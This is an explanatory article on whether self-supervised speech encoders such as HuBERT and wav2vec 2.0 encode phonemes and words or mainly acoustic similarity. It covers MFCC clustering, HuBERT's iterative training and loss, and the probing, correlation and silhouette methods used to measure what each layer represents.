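# Do self-supervised speech encoders such as HuBERT learn linguistic structure or acoustic similarity?

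## What is the difference between sounding alike and being the same linguistic unit?

A speech encoder is a neural network that turns a recording into a sequence of vectors, which are lists of numbers that other software can compare and classify. Two of the best known, wav2vec 2.0 (2020) and HuBERT (2021), learn from recordings without transcripts. In their review of the field, *Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning*, Mohamed, Lee and colleagues (2022) call such training self-supervised because the labels come from the input data itself. The training software hides parts of a recording and adjusts the network so that the network learns to identify what belongs in the gaps.

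Speech recognisers, accent classifiers and other tools built on these vectors work well. This may be because the vectors reflect the units of a language, such as its consonants, vowels and words, or because they mostly reflect which stretches of audio sound alike. Sorting by sound would already help these tools a lot, because a word usually sounds much the same each time someone says it. Telling the two explanations apart takes a little signal processing and phonetics.

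### From a sound wave to a vector

A sound wave is a rapid variation in air pressure. A computer records it by measuring the pressure many times a second, 16,000 for HuBERT's input. Software then cuts the recording into frames so short that the sound hardly changes within one. A HuBERT frame lasts 20 milliseconds. Huo and Dunbar (2026), in *Do speech foundation models really learn words?*, put the average consonant or vowel at around 65 milliseconds, so an average one covers about three frames.

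The spectrum of a frame shows how much energy the sound has at each frequency. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the textbook chapter *Phonetics and Speech Feature Extraction*, measure it for a woman saying "she just had a baby" on the telephone. Her vowel in "had" has peaks near 930 and 1,860 hertz, while her vowel in "she" has peaks at 540 and 2,581 hertz. These peaks are formants, resonances of the mouth and throat that move as the tongue moves, and the lowest two largely determine which vowel it is. Formants also differ from speaker to speaker, so the vowel in "had" has no single spectrum.

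Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, or MFCCs, are a compact summary of the spectrum. The software adds up the energy in a series of frequency bands, takes the logarithm of each total, and then describes the shape of the resulting curve with a handful of numbers, broad outline first. The bands follow the mel scale, which approximates human pitch perception:

mel(f) = 1127 · ln(1 + f/700)

On the mel scale, the step from 200 to 300 hertz covers about 119 mels, while the step from 4,000 to 4,100 covers about 24, so low frequencies are represented in much finer detail. The usual MFCC method keeps twelve coefficients, adds one number for loudness, and then adds the rate of change of all thirteen and the rate of change of that rate, which makes 39 numbers per frame. Aalto University's *Cepstrum and MFCC*, another textbook chapter, explains that MFCCs keep the broad shape of the spectrum, which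 identifies vowels, and discard the fine detail that carries pitch. HuBERT's first training targets are clusters of MFCC frames, so they are acoustic, but the hand-designed processing behind them already gives more weight to the part of the sound that distinguishes one vowel from another.

An encoder's own vectors are longer and harder to interpret. In the base version of HuBERT, seven convolutional layers process short stretches of audio and feed twelve transformer layers, which can use the whole recording. Each layer computes a new vector for every frame from the output of the layer below, and in the transformer layers these vectors are 768 numbers long. A frame therefore has one representation per layer, and the later ones can reflect sounds from well before or after it. To find out what a layer's vectors hold, researchers keep the encoder frozen and train a probe, a small classifier or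 regression model, on those vectors.

The other common tool is cosine similarity, which measures whether two vectors point the same way:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. It uses every dimension, and Huo and Dunbar warn that irrelevant dimensions can "drown out" information that the vector contains. Suppose each vector had only two numbers, a large one that varied with the speaker and a small one that varied with the vowel. Anna's "ee" is (10, 1), Anna's "ah" is (10, −1), and Ben's "ee" is (−10, 1). The cosine similarity between Anna's two different vowels is 0.98, while between Anna's "ee" and Ben's "ee" it is −0.98. By this measure, the vectors appear to encode only the speaker, yet a probe that reads only the small number identifies the vowel correctly every time.

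So the information a probe can decode from a representation may not be the information that dominates its distances, and neither determines what a particular classifier uses. For example, a dialect classifier trained on Anna and Ben could rely on either number, and the large one would be enough if they came from different regions.

### Phones, phonemes and dialects

A phone, written in square brackets, is a speech sound as someone pronounces it. A phoneme, written between slashes, is a sound category that can distinguish words in a particular language. English has separate phonemes /p/ and /b/ because "pat" and "bat" are different words. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *How Do Computers Understand Human Speech*, describes phones as the physical sounds for intended phonemes.

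Two sounds can differ audibly and still be the same linguistic unit. *Probing self-supervised speech models for phonetic and phonemic information* (Martin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the "l" sounds in "lean" and "milk". The first is "clear" and the second is "dark", made with the back of the tongue raised, and an attentive listener can hear the difference. But no two English words differ only in which "l" they contain. A speaker who swapped the two sounds would seem slightly foreign but would still be saying "lean" and "milk". The two sounds are allophones, different phones that count as the same phoneme.

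Different sounds can also be the same linguistic unit. The "p" of "peak" comes with a small puff of air, called aspiration. The "p" of "speak" does not, and on its own it is hard to tell from the "b" of "beak", but English speakers still treat it as a /p/. Hindi uses aspiration to tell words apart: *pal* means "moment" and *phal* means "fruit". A phoneme therefore depends on which differences a language uses to distinguish words, so no one can measure it in a single recording.

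A dialect is a larger unit still, a system of pronunciation, word choice and grammar that a group of people share. *North Sámi Dialect Identification with Self-supervised Speech Models* (Kakouros and Hiovain-Asikainen, 2023) lists differences in phonology (the sound system), morphology (the forms words take) and vocabulary among the four main dialects of North Sámi, a language of northern Scandinavia and Finland. Some dialect differences therefore appear in written text. *Finnish Dialect Identification* (2021) reports a classifier that picked the right one of 23 Finnish dialects 57% of the time from transcripts alone.

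A person's voice is distinct from their dialect, and two neighbours with the same dialect may differ greatly in timbre and habitual pitch. But a dataset can make the two hard to separate. Kuparinen (2026), in *Effects of Speaker Bias in Dialect Identification and Automatic Transcription*, notes that a handful of speakers often represent a whole dialect area; one Norwegian collection has three speakers from the Helgeland region. With so few speakers, a classifier can identify the dialect by recognising the person. The Finnish classifier's accuracy rose from 57% to 85% when it also had the audio, which could mean that it picked up regional pronunciation. But Kuparinen points out that its developers split the data by utterance, so the same people appeared in training and testing. Some of the gain may come from recognising voices, and we can't tell how much from these two accuracy figures.

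### Ways for two recordings to be alike

"Similar" can thus mean several things, and a pair of recordings that match in one respect may differ in the next.

| Level | What the recordings share | A pair that matches here but differs elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Channel and voice | Microphone, room, background noise, speaker | One person saying "lean" and then "dog" into the same phone |
| Spectrum | Distribution of energy over frequency | Two different vowels from two speakers whose formants happen to fall close together |
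| Phone | The sound as pronounced, whoever says it | The "p" of "speak" and the "b" of "beak" |
| Phoneme | A category that distinguishes words | The "l" of "lean" and the "l" of "milk" |
| Word form | The same sequence of phonemes | Dutch *brigade* and its plural *brigaden* |
| Meaning | The same or a related sense | "Sofa" and "couch" |

The Dutch pair comes from de Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*. They describe speech as organised along two scales, how long a unit lasts and how far it is from the raw signal, and the table roughly follows that order. The table leaves out speaking style and emotion, which Mohamed and colleagues include in what a recording carries beyond its words. It also leaves out grammatical properties, which Pasad, Chien and colleagues, in *What Do Self-Supervised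 Speech Models Know About Words?*, examine separately from pronunciation and meaning.

The table also shows that the same phoneme varies with the speaker, the neighbouring sounds and the room, which speech scientists call the lack of invariance. People recognise the phoneme despite this variation, without noticing it. Researchers disagree about whether a network trained only to fill gaps in audio learns to do the same or just becomes very good at what the top two rows describe.

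### Three readings of the evidence

One reading is that the encoders mostly sort speech by surface sound. This fits their training, which never gives the network words or phonemes, and HuBERT's targets begin as clusters of short-term spectra. It also fits an earlier experiment, described by Huo and Dunbar, in which synonyms had much weaker cosine similarity than words that sound nearly the same. Kuparinen found that dialect classifiers built on such encoders depended heavily on familiarity with the speakers, and *Revisiting Accent Classification with DistilHuBERT* (2026), which tests a compact version of HuBERT, raises the same worry about accent classifiers trained and tested on the same voices. On this reading, a probe can pick out an /l/ or an /s/ because these sounds are acoustically distinct.

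The opposing view is that the encoders learn abstract linguistic categories. The common argument for this, as Huo and Dunbar summarise it, is that a network could not succeed at the prediction task without representing the structure behind the signal, much as text models learn the meanings of words by predicting them from context. This argument depends on whether the task really requires such structure, since a network might guess a hidden stretch of audio well just by knowing which sounds tend to follow which. There is also direct evidence. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d]*, studied encoder representations across 96 languages and found that phonological features correspond to consistent directions. Subtracting the vector for [t] from the vector for [d] and adding the difference to [p] gives [b]. Huo and Dunbar removed phoneme information from the vectors and could still identify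 words in the later layers.

The abstract structure an encoder learns need not match the categories in a linguistics textbook, though. In *Emergent morpho-phonological representations in self-supervised speech models*, Gauthier, Breiss and colleagues (2025) found that encoders optimised for word recognition have a regular geometry linking English nouns and verbs to their inflected forms. The geometry followed patterns that recur across many pairs of English words, often but not always because of a grammatical ending, rather than directly following phonemes or the endings themselves. This result does not fit either reading well, because the geometry is neither mere acoustic resemblance nor a copy of linguists' categories.

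The remaining interpretation is that the encoders represent both linguistic and acoustic information, and that the answer depends on the layer, the training and the measure. Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, trained HuBERT from scratch and probed every transformer layer throughout training. The probes could recover absolute pitch almost from the start, and always did so best from the lowest layer. They could barely recover phoneme identity after 100 training steps, scoring 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but reached 0.76 by the end. They recovered phoneme identity best from the fifth layer when HuBERT was trained to predict MFCC clusters, and from the ninth when it was trained to predict clusters of an earlier model's representations. De Heer Kloots and colleagues, working with Dutch, likewise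 found that every linguistic measure peaked higher when the targets were clusters of model representations.

This last reading is the easiest to defend, but it is not very informative until someone specifies the layer, training run and measure. It also does not answer the original question. Tanibata and colleagues took their phoneme labels from TIMIT, a collection of American English speech in which annotators marked 61 kinds of sound by hand. The researchers merged these into 38 classes. A probe could do well on those classes by recognising the typical sound of each, so a score of 0.76 shows that the information is present but not whether it is about phones or phonemes.

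### Why the readings are hard to separate

Sounds that belong to the same phoneme mostly resemble each other, and instances of the same word nearly always do. As Martin and colleagues put it, the phonetic and phonemic levels are highly correlated in practice, so acoustic similarity and linguistic structure predict the same grouping for the great majority of recordings. The same problem arises with the grammar and meaning of words. A representation that encoded only the sequence /kæt/ would still identify the word "cat", and anyone who knows the word also knows that it is a noun and refers to an animal. Huo and Dunbar conclude that decoding grammatical or semantic properties from a representation does not prove that it encodes more than the word's form.

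Even the striking results can fit either explanation. Choi and colleagues found that the length of their voicing vector tracks how strongly voiced the sound is, and that scaling the vector produces a continuum between [p] and [b]. One would expect both findings if the encoder had a feature for voicing, but also if it closely followed the acoustics of voicing.

The two accounts make different predictions only when acoustic similarity and linguistic category would group speech differently. An encoder that groups sounds by acoustic similarity should place the "p" of "speak" near the "b" of "beak", while one that groups them by phoneme should place it near the "p" of "peak". The two kinds of "l" provide a similar test, as do homophones and speakers of one dialect with very different voices. Such cases are rare and hard to test cleanly. The "p" of "speak" always follows an "s", and Martin and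 colleagues point out that a probe could get the right answer by detecting the "s" alone, so they designed their comparison to prevent this. Homophones are also imperfect tests, because people may pronounce two words slightly differently even when their phonetic transcriptions match, as de Heer Kloots and colleagues caution.

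## How does HuBERT turn clusters of sound into a trained model?

HuBERT's training has two rounds. The first round sorts frames of speech into 100 numbered clusters by how they sound, hides parts of each recording, and trains a network to predict the cluster numbers of the hidden frames. The second round sorts the frames again, using the trained network's vectors, and trains a new network on the new numbers. *HuBERT* (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method, which is named after BERT, a text model that learns by predicting hidden words. Newer encoders score higher than HuBERT on standard tests, but many still learn by predicting clusters.

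### Making the first labels

The base version of HuBERT learned from LibriSpeech, 960 hours of English audiobooks read by volunteers, without using any transcripts. The software first computes the 39 MFCC numbers for each frame. The k-means algorithm then sorts the frames into 100 clusters. It picks 100 starting points, assigns every frame to the nearest one, moves each point to the average of the frames assigned to it, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters are stable. Each frame's cluster number becomes its pseudo-label, which the network is later trained to predict.

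How the algorithm groups frames depends on how it measures distance. In this example with invented numbers, Anna and Ben each say "beat" and "bit", and we describe each vowel by its pitch and its first (lowest) formant. We run k-means with two clusters, using Anna's "beat" and Ben's "bit" as the starting centers.

| Vowel | Pitch (Hz) | First formant (Hz) | Cluster using both numbers | Cluster using the formant only |
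|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's "beat" | 220 | 320 | A | A |
| Anna's "bit" | 210 | 400 | A | B |
| Ben's "beat" | 120 | 290 | B | A |
| Ben's "bit" | 110 | 370 | B | B |

With both numbers, Anna's "bit" is 81 units from her "beat" and 104 from Ben's "bit", so the algorithm groups it with her "beat". It also groups Ben's two vowels together, so each cluster contains one speaker. With the formant alone, Anna's "bit" is 80 units from her "beat" but only 30 from Ben's "bit", so each cluster contains one vowel. The recordings and the algorithm are the same in both cases.

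MFCCs are closer to the formant-only distance, because they largely leave out pitch. But formants also vary between speakers, and MFCCs include loudness, so the real clusters reflect the speaker's voice and much else as well as the vowel. Hsu and colleagues compared the clusters with phone labels that a speech recogniser had aligned with the audio. If you name each of the 100 clusters after its most common phone, you get the right phone for about a third of frames. Each phone's frames are also spread across many clusters, and on average the cluster with the most of them holds only 10%.

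### Predicting the hidden frames

The network's input is the raw sound wave, which includes everything the MFCCs leave out. Its convolutional layers turn this into one vector per frame. The software then picks 8% of the frames at random as starting points and hides ten frames from each, replacing their vectors with a single learned placeholder. The spans can overlap, so this hides a little over half of the recording. Each span lasts at least 200 milliseconds, about as long as three average consonants or vowels, so the network usually has to predict whole sounds rather than just continue one that has already begun.

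For each hidden frame, the last transformer layer produces a vector o. A learned matrix A reduces it from 768 numbers to 256, and the training also learns a vector e(c) of the same length for every cluster c. The predicted probability of cluster c is

p(c) = exp( cos(A·o, e(c)) / τ ) / Σₖ exp( cos(A·o, e(k)) / τ )

where cos is cosine similarity, the sum runs over all the clusters, and τ is a constant, 0.1, that sharpens the differences. If the similarity is 0.8 for one cluster and 0.5 for another, the first gets about 20 times the probability of the second, since exp(0.3/0.1) is about 20. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

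L = −Σₜ log p(zₜ)

where t runs over the hidden frames and zₜ is the pseudo-label of frame t. A network that spread its probability evenly over 100 clusters would score 4.6 per frame, and one that gave the correct cluster a probability of one half would score 0.69.

After training, the matrix and the cluster vectors are no longer needed. To build a speech recogniser, Hsu and colleagues added a new output layer that predicts letters and trained the network further on transcribed speech.

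### Training again on the model's own clusters

The first network trained for 250,000 steps. Hsu and colleagues then ran the recordings through it and grouped the vectors from its sixth transformer layer into 500 clusters. A new network, starting from random weights, used these clusters as its labels and trained for 400,000 steps. Each training run with fixed labels is called an iteration, and the base model that most people download comes from the second. For two larger versions, Hsu and colleagues clustered vectors from the ninth layer of that model and trained on 60,000 hours of audio.

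The new labels match phones much better than the old ones. Hsu and colleagues measured how much knowing a frame's cluster reduces uncertainty about its phone. With 500 clusters, the reduction is 29% for MFCCs and 69% for the first model's sixth layer. So a network trained to predict crude acoustic labels developed, halfway up, representations that sort speech into phones far better than those labels did.

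### Two opposing pressures

How can that happen? Yeh, Bell and Tang (2026), in *Learning Speech Representations with Variational Predictive Coding*, show that HuBERT's procedure amounts to reducing the following quantity for each hidden frame:

½‖x − v(z)‖² − log p(z | audible frames)

Here x is the frame's acoustic description, z is its cluster, and v(z) is the centre of that cluster. The left-hand term is small when frames lie close to their cluster centres. K-means reduces this term without using neighbouring frames, so it makes the labels reflect acoustic similarity. The right-hand term is the prediction loss, which is small when the hidden label is easy to predict from the surrounding speech.

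The network predicts hidden labels better if it has learned which sounds follow which. Suppose it hears an "s", then a gap, then "ree". English rules out most consonants for the gap but allows those in "spree", "street" and "screen", and the rest of the sentence may settle which word it is. But the label also depends on the acoustics of the recording, so training favors learning about voices and rooms too. If Anna's "t" and Ben's "t" fall in different clusters, the network predicts better if it also represents whose voice it is, which it can infer from any audible part of the recording.

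HuBERT reduces the two terms separately, first with k-means and then by training the network, so the labels stay fixed regardless of how predictable they are. Yeh and colleagues found that reducing both together improved phone classification, pitch tracking, speaker recognition and speech recognition.

Hsu and colleagues tested how much the prediction from context contributes. They trained some networks to predict labels only for hidden frames and others only for audible frames, using labels of varying quality. After 100,000 steps, they trained each network further on ten hours of transcribed speech and measured its word error rate, roughly the percentage of words it got wrong.

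| Source of the labels | Number of labels | Phone uncertainty removed | Word errors, hidden frames only | Word errors, audible frames only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFCC clusters | 50 | 23% | 18.7% | 94.6% |
| MFCC clusters | 100 | 24% | 17.9% | 96.4% |
| MFCC clusters | 500 | 28% | 18.4% | 97.7% |
| First model, layer 6 | 500 | 64% | 11.9% | 23.3% |
| Second model, layer 9 | 500 | 70% | 10.8% | 13.8% |
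| Recogniser trained on transcripts | 8,976 | 81% | 10.4% | 9.8% |

With the same audio and the same 100 MFCC clusters as labels, the recogniser got about 18% of words wrong when the network had learned to predict the clusters of hidden frames, and 96% when it had learned to predict those of audible frames. The network can compute an audible frame's cluster directly from the sound, so it only learns to imitate k-means. To predict a hidden frame's cluster, it has to use the context, and what it learns by doing so is useful for recognising words. This is good evidence that HuBERT does more than store its acoustic targets, but it doesn't show that the network learns phonemes, because knowing which acoustic clusters tend to follow which might be enough to explain the lower error rate.

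### Do the labels have to be accurate?

Hsu and colleagues argue that "consistency of the targets, not just their correctness" matters. The labels are consistent if similar sounds get the same label wherever they occur and the labels do not change during training. The network can then learn regularities in the sequence even if the labels match phones poorly.

The table only partly supports this claim. Labels that remove just a quarter of the uncertainty about the phone still produced a recogniser that got four words in five right. But replacing them with labels from the second model cut errors by 40%, so more accurate labels clearly help. Longer training makes up much of the difference. With the 100 MFCC clusters, errors fell from 17.9% after 100,000 steps to 11.7% after 800,000, about what the first model's layer-6 labels achieved after 100,000.

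A harder test is to use labels that were never fitted to speech. Chiu, Qin and colleagues (2022) did this in *Self-supervised Learning with Random-projection Quantizer for Speech Recognition* with a method called BEST-RQ, which multiplies each frame's acoustic features by a random matrix and labels the frame with the nearest of a set of random vectors. The matrix and vectors never change. In *Enhancing BEST-RQ Pseudo-Label Quality through Online Refinement for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained recognisers on 100 hours of transcribed speech and tested them on the harder part of LibriSpeech. The error rate was 14.7% without pre-training, 10.1% after pre-training on random labels, and 8.8% when the labels were gradually refined during pre-training. With only one hour of transcribed speech, the three figures were 93.0%, 16.9% and 14.8%, so the random labels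 accounted for nearly all of the gain. These figures slightly overstate the benefit of random labels, because results vary with the random draw and Xu and colleagues used the best of five.

Random labels still reflect the acoustics. Two frames with nearly the same features are usually closest to the same random vector, so the labels are consistent in the sense that Hsu and colleagues intend. But the random method gives no extra weight to the acoustic differences that matter in speech.

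*Exploring Prediction Targets in Masked Pre-Training for Speech Foundation Models* (2024) tests a similar starting point within HuBERT's own procedure, taking the first labels from clusters of an untrained network's vectors. HuBERT then needed six iterations to stop improving, compared with three when it started from MFCCs, and its phone error rate ended at 5.1% rather than 4.7%. The knowledge of speech built into MFCCs evidently saves time but makes only a modest difference to the result.

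The number of labels also does not need to be close to the number of phonemes, which is about 40 in English. In the same experiments, raising the number of clusters in the third iteration from 500 to 25,000 reduced the phone error rate from 4.7% to 3.9%. The researchers attribute the improvement to finer detail about how neighbouring sounds affect each other. If HuBERT worked by discovering a phoneme inventory and then predicting it, one would expect such fine labels to hurt performance.

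A more controlled test of label content used an encoder called S-JEPA. In *S-JEPA*, Ioannides, Kieback and colleagues (2026) replaced the single cluster number with a set of probabilities, so that a frame between two sounds can belong 60% to one cluster and 40% to another. In *Cluster Assignments in Soft Targets Shape Speech Representations*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the same network on scrambled versions of these targets, leaving each frame's most likely cluster in place and shuffling the remaining probabilities among the other 99 clusters. The scrambling made phones harder to identify from the network's vectors in all three pairs of training runs, but by only 1.6, 0.1 and 1.1 percentage points. It also reduced how well the vectors predicted rapid changes in the spectrum. The experiment was small, with 20 hours of speech and 10,000 training steps. Each frame also got its own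 shuffle, so similar frames no longer had similar secondary probabilities, and the scrambling damaged the consistency of the targets as well as their content.

### What changes from one iteration to the next

wav2vec 2.0 has almost the same architecture as HuBERT and also learns from hidden frames, but it makes its targets differently. It learns its own set of sound codes while it trains, so the targets keep changing, and there is only one round of training. Its loss has the same form as HuBERT's, but the sum runs over a different set. HuBERT has to pick the right label from all the clusters, while wav2vec 2.0 has to pick the right code from a sample taken from other hidden frames of the same recording. This is called a contrastive loss.

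Earlier studies had found that information about words and phonemes drops off in wav2vec 2.0's last layers but not in HuBERT's. Huo and Dunbar (2025), in *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0*, asked whether the loss or the repeated clustering was responsible. They built cHuBERT, which combines HuBERT's fixed cluster labels with wav2vec 2.0's contrastive loss. They trained HuBERT and cHuBERT for two iterations of 250,000 steps each. In the second iteration, both models used the same labels, 500 clusters from the sixth layer of the first-iteration HuBERT.

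They then measured canonical correlation, which reflects how closely combinations of the numbers in a layer's vectors track a set of labels, here the identity of the phoneme, word or speaker. The loss made no comparable difference to any of the three. The iteration did:

- In the first-iteration models, the correlation with word identity peaked at about 0.60 in layers 6 and 7 and then fell almost to its starting level. In the second-iteration models, it peaked at about 0.66 in layer 9 and fell much less.
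- Past layer 9, the correlation with phonemes dropped sharply in the first iteration but not in the second.
- The correlation with speaker identity was highest in the last layers of the first-iteration models and fell there in the second iteration.

A third HuBERT iteration raised the word correlation again and lowered the speaker correlation further, while the phoneme correlation stayed about the same. To check whether longer training alone could explain the effect of a second iteration, Huo and Dunbar trained a wav2vec 2.0 model for 500,000 steps, as many as two HuBERT iterations combined. It still behaved like the first-iteration models. All of these models are base-sized and were trained on English audiobooks, so the result might not hold for larger models or more varied speech.

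MFCC clusters depend partly on the speaker's voice, so a network trained to predict them benefits from keeping speaker information right up to its output. The network's sixth layer takes context into account and distinguishes phones more clearly, so clustering its representations produces labels that depend less on the voice. The next network, trained on those labels, benefits less from keeping speaker information near its output. Huo and Dunbar suggest that each round of training extends the abstraction that the previous one began. They add that every LibriSpeech recording has a single speaker, so HuBERT never processes two voices together and has no direct way to learn how voices differ.

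The network still encodes the speaker after repeated iterations. *Exploring Prediction Targets in Masked Pre-Training for Speech Foundation Models* also reports how well a simple classifier can identify speakers from each iteration. Its accuracy rose from 73% in the first iteration to 81% in the second and 82% in the third, while the phone error rate fell from 8.7% to 5.4% and then 4.7%. This appears to conflict with Huo and Dunbar, probably because they found the fall in speaker correlation in the last layers, whereas the classifier could use a weighted mixture of all layers, including lower ones where the voice is still easy to identify. Using only HuBERT's top layers will give representations that are less sensitive to voices than using all of them.

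De Heer Kloots and colleagues trained two copies each of wav2vec 2.0, first-iteration HuBERT and second-iteration HuBERT on 831 hours of Dutch speech, and compared them after 100,000 steps. Second-iteration HuBERT had higher peak scores, including for parts of speech and sentence structure. Its labels came from the sixth layer of the first-iteration model, where these two properties were no easier to find than in a network trained on non-speech sounds. The second model therefore represented grammar better than the source of its labels did, which is hard to explain if networks learn only what their targets contain. The extra structure most likely comes from the task of predicting from context.

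### Why the last layers resemble the targets

In first-iteration models, the match with phones declines sharply in the last layers because the top of the network has to predict the labels. If the labels are clusters of MFCCs, it must turn its representation back into something close to MFCCs, including details unrelated to which phone is being spoken. When Hsu and colleagues clustered each layer in turn, the first model's clusters matched phones best around layer 6 and much worse in the last few layers, which they suspected had learned to "mimic" the bad labels. In the second model, the match generally improved towards the top.

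Vielzeuf (2024), in *Investigating the 'Autoencoder Behavior' in Speech Self-Supervised Models*, calls this the autoencoder behaviour, after networks that learn to reproduce their own input. Because of it, people who adapt wav2vec 2.0 for speech recognition often reset its top layers to random values, which discards part of a compute-intensive training run. To reduce the problem, Vielzeuf divided HuBERT's usual number of training steps over ten iterations instead of two, making each iteration longer than the last and taking the labels from progressively higher layers. The layer with the most information about words moved from the ninth to the eleventh. On the harder LibriSpeech test, a recogniser built on this model had a word error rate of 9.2%, against 9.6% for Vielzeuf's own copy of the original procedure, a difference too small to be sure of. Ten iterations of equal length did worse,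 at 10.7%, probably because too much of the training used the crude early labels.

The last layer of a first-iteration HuBERT model resembles acoustic features because the model is trained to predict labels derived from them, so that resemblance is weak evidence of what the rest of the network has learned. A second-iteration model's last layer also resembles its targets, but those targets are already closer to phones. Comparing two encoders by their last layers can therefore amount to comparing their training labels.

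### Dropping the restart

HuBERT's procedure is also slow and awkward, because someone has to stop the training, choose which layer to cluster, cluster its vectors and restart training from scratch. Recent encoders avoid this by updating the labels as they train. In S-JEPA, the first phase uses 100 fixed MFCC clusters, as HuBERT does, and the second uses 500 clusters of the network's own vectors, which shift gradually as the network changes. The training software chooses the layer automatically. With 52 million parameters, S-JEPA is about half the size of base HuBERT and less accurate, with 12.1% word errors on a standard test against HuBERT's 6.4%, but it beats other encoders of its size. For over a third of frames in held-out speech, S-JEPA's predictions were at least as uncertain as an even choice between two clusters, so giving each frame a single cluster number often forces a choice.

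*SpidR* (Poli, Luthra and colleagues, 2025) takes its labels from eight layers of a second copy of the network, which is a slowly updated average of the first. Each layer of the trained network predicts the labels of the matching layer in the copy. SpidR trains in a day on 16 GPUs, while HuBERT takes a week, and it outperforms HuBERT as a basis for language models that learn from speech alone. One test is whether such a model assigns a higher probability to the real word "brick" than to the invented "blick".

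These methods update their labels far more often than HuBERT but more gradually than wav2vec 2.0, whose codes change at every step. Huo and Dunbar had suggested that the update rate might matter, since a network that learns its labels and representations together is training on targets that keep changing. SpidR's results show that labels don't need to stay fixed for long periods, at least if they change slowly enough.

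### When the structure appears

Researchers can also test copies of a network saved at different points in training. De Heer Kloots and colleagues did this for all six Dutch models, tracking nine kinds of structure, from raw acoustics through phones, syllables and words to grammar. For categories such as phones, they used silhouette scores, which are high when examples of one category lie close together and far from examples of other categories. As a control, they ran the same tests on a wav2vec 2.0 model trained on 900 hours of environmental sounds.

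In a wav2vec 2.0 model trained on Dutch, the match with acoustic features developed first and neared its maximum within 10,000 steps. Most of the linguistic scores overtook the non-speech control around the same point, but parts of speech took about 25,000 steps and sentence structure about 50,000. First-iteration HuBERT followed a similar order. In second-iteration HuBERT, the kinds of structure developed more nearly in parallel, and phones and syllables, which its labels already reflected best, matured first. Word meaning sometimes matured before word form, so the order was not strictly from simple to abstract. This suggests to the team that the length of a unit matters more than how abstract it is.

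All the test recordings came from a single male narrator, which sensibly kept differences between voices from distorting the clusters. But the scores therefore measure how well the models separate phones and words within one voice, not whether they group together the same vowel spoken by different people.

The English models of Tanibata and colleagues do cover many speakers, and some of their apparent linguistic knowledge needed hardly any training. A probe could find phone boundaries with a score of 0.65 to 0.68 after 100 steps, and HuBERT's score was still only 0.76 after 650,000. A boundary is often just an abrupt change in the spectrum, which a nearly untrained network preserves. Unlike boundaries and absolute pitch, phoneme identity was barely readable at 100 steps, but its score reached 0.48 after 5,000 steps and was still rising when training ended.

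HuBERT's phoneme scores peak in a higher layer in the second model than in the first, and the second model's longer training does not explain the shift. When Tanibata and colleagues compared the two models after 250,000 steps each, the peak was already in the ninth layer of the second model, compared with the fifth layer of the first. A purely linear probe gave the same peak layers, so the shift did not depend on a powerful probe. Nearly all the improvement was in the upper half of the network. Between the end of the first iteration and the end of the second, the average phoneme score rose from 0.61 to 0.74 in the top three layers and from 0.67 to 0.68 in the bottom three. Over the same period, absolute pitch became harder to decode from the middle layers.

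Affricates such as the "ch" in "church" improved by 0.18 from the first model to the second, while plosives such as [p] and [t] improved by only 0.02 and ended up the hardest to identify. Tanibata and colleagues suggest that the second model helps most with sounds that depend on their context. Plosives fit this explanation poorly, because listeners identify them partly from context, by how the formants of the neighbouring vowel move.

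In the same study, wav2vec 2.0 scored higher on phonemes than HuBERT, 0.83 against 0.76, even though it had only one round of training. This seems to contradict the advantage Huo and Dunbar found for repeated clustering, but wav2vec 2.0 processed nearly four times as much audio per step, and Tanibata and colleagues warn against comparing the two models' absolute scores. They also trained only one copy of each model. Their most reliable evidence is the comparison between the two HuBERT models, which had the same architecture and loss but different labels.

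## How do researchers measure what a speech encoder represents?

The evidence about HuBERT's iterations came from three kinds of measurement. Tanibata and colleagues trained probes, Huo and Dunbar computed canonical correlations, and de Heer Kloots and colleagues used silhouette scores. Each method gives one number per layer, but the results aren't interchangeable because the same layer can do well on one measure and badly on another.

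### Probes

Researchers fit a probe to one part of the labelled data and test it on the rest. The simplest kind is linear. It multiplies the vector h by a matrix A of learned weights, adds a constant b for each label, and converts the totals into probabilities:

p(label | h) = softmax(A·h + b)

With 768 numbers per vector and 38 phoneme classes, A has about 29,000 weights. Tanibata and colleagues mainly used a small neural network with a hidden layer of 256 units, which has about 206,000. The hidden layer can extract information that no weighted sum would, but it also lets the probe compute more of the phoneme distinctions itself instead of reading them from the encoder's vectors. *InsideSSL* (2026) uses only linear probes so that its scores reflect how accessible the information is. *Speech Self-Supervised Representations Benchmarking* (2023) found that the results of standard benchmarks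 depend on which classifier is used with the encoder.

A probe can also succeed indirectly, such as by recognising a word to identify its grammatical category. Careful labelling rules out some of these indirect methods. When Tanibata and colleagues probed for high and low pitch, they labelled each frame relative to its speaker's median pitch and tested the probe on speakers who were not in its training data, so the probe could not succeed by learning that some people have high voices.

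### Distances and clusters

Researchers can compare the vectors for two words by computing their cosine similarity, without training another model. The raw similarity means little because the vectors in these networks tend to point in similar directions. In *Self-Supervised Speech Representations are More Phonetic than Semantic*, Choi, Pasad and colleagues (2024) therefore subtracted the average similarity of randomly paired words from all their results. They used the similarity between two recordings of the same word as the upper limit.

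The silhouette score does something similar for whole categories. For each example,

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance to the rest of its own category and b is its average distance to the nearest other category. If an [s] lies 0.2 from the other [s] sounds on average and 0.5 from the nearest other phone, its score is 0.6. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a score near 0 means that the categories overlap.

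Many studies compute silhouette scores only after a supervised projection such as linear discriminant analysis, which uses the labels to find the few directions that best separate the categories and discards the rest. The projection can determine whether clusters appear. In *The Curious Case of Visual Grounding*, Sauter, Zuidema and de Heer Kloots (2025) built 14 groups of similar-sounding words, such as "handshake", "handbrake" and "handbook", all from one speaker. The groups hardly clustered in wav2vec 2.0's full 768-dimensional vectors, or in the eight directions along which the vectors varied most. They separated clearly in the eight directions found by linear discriminant analysis.

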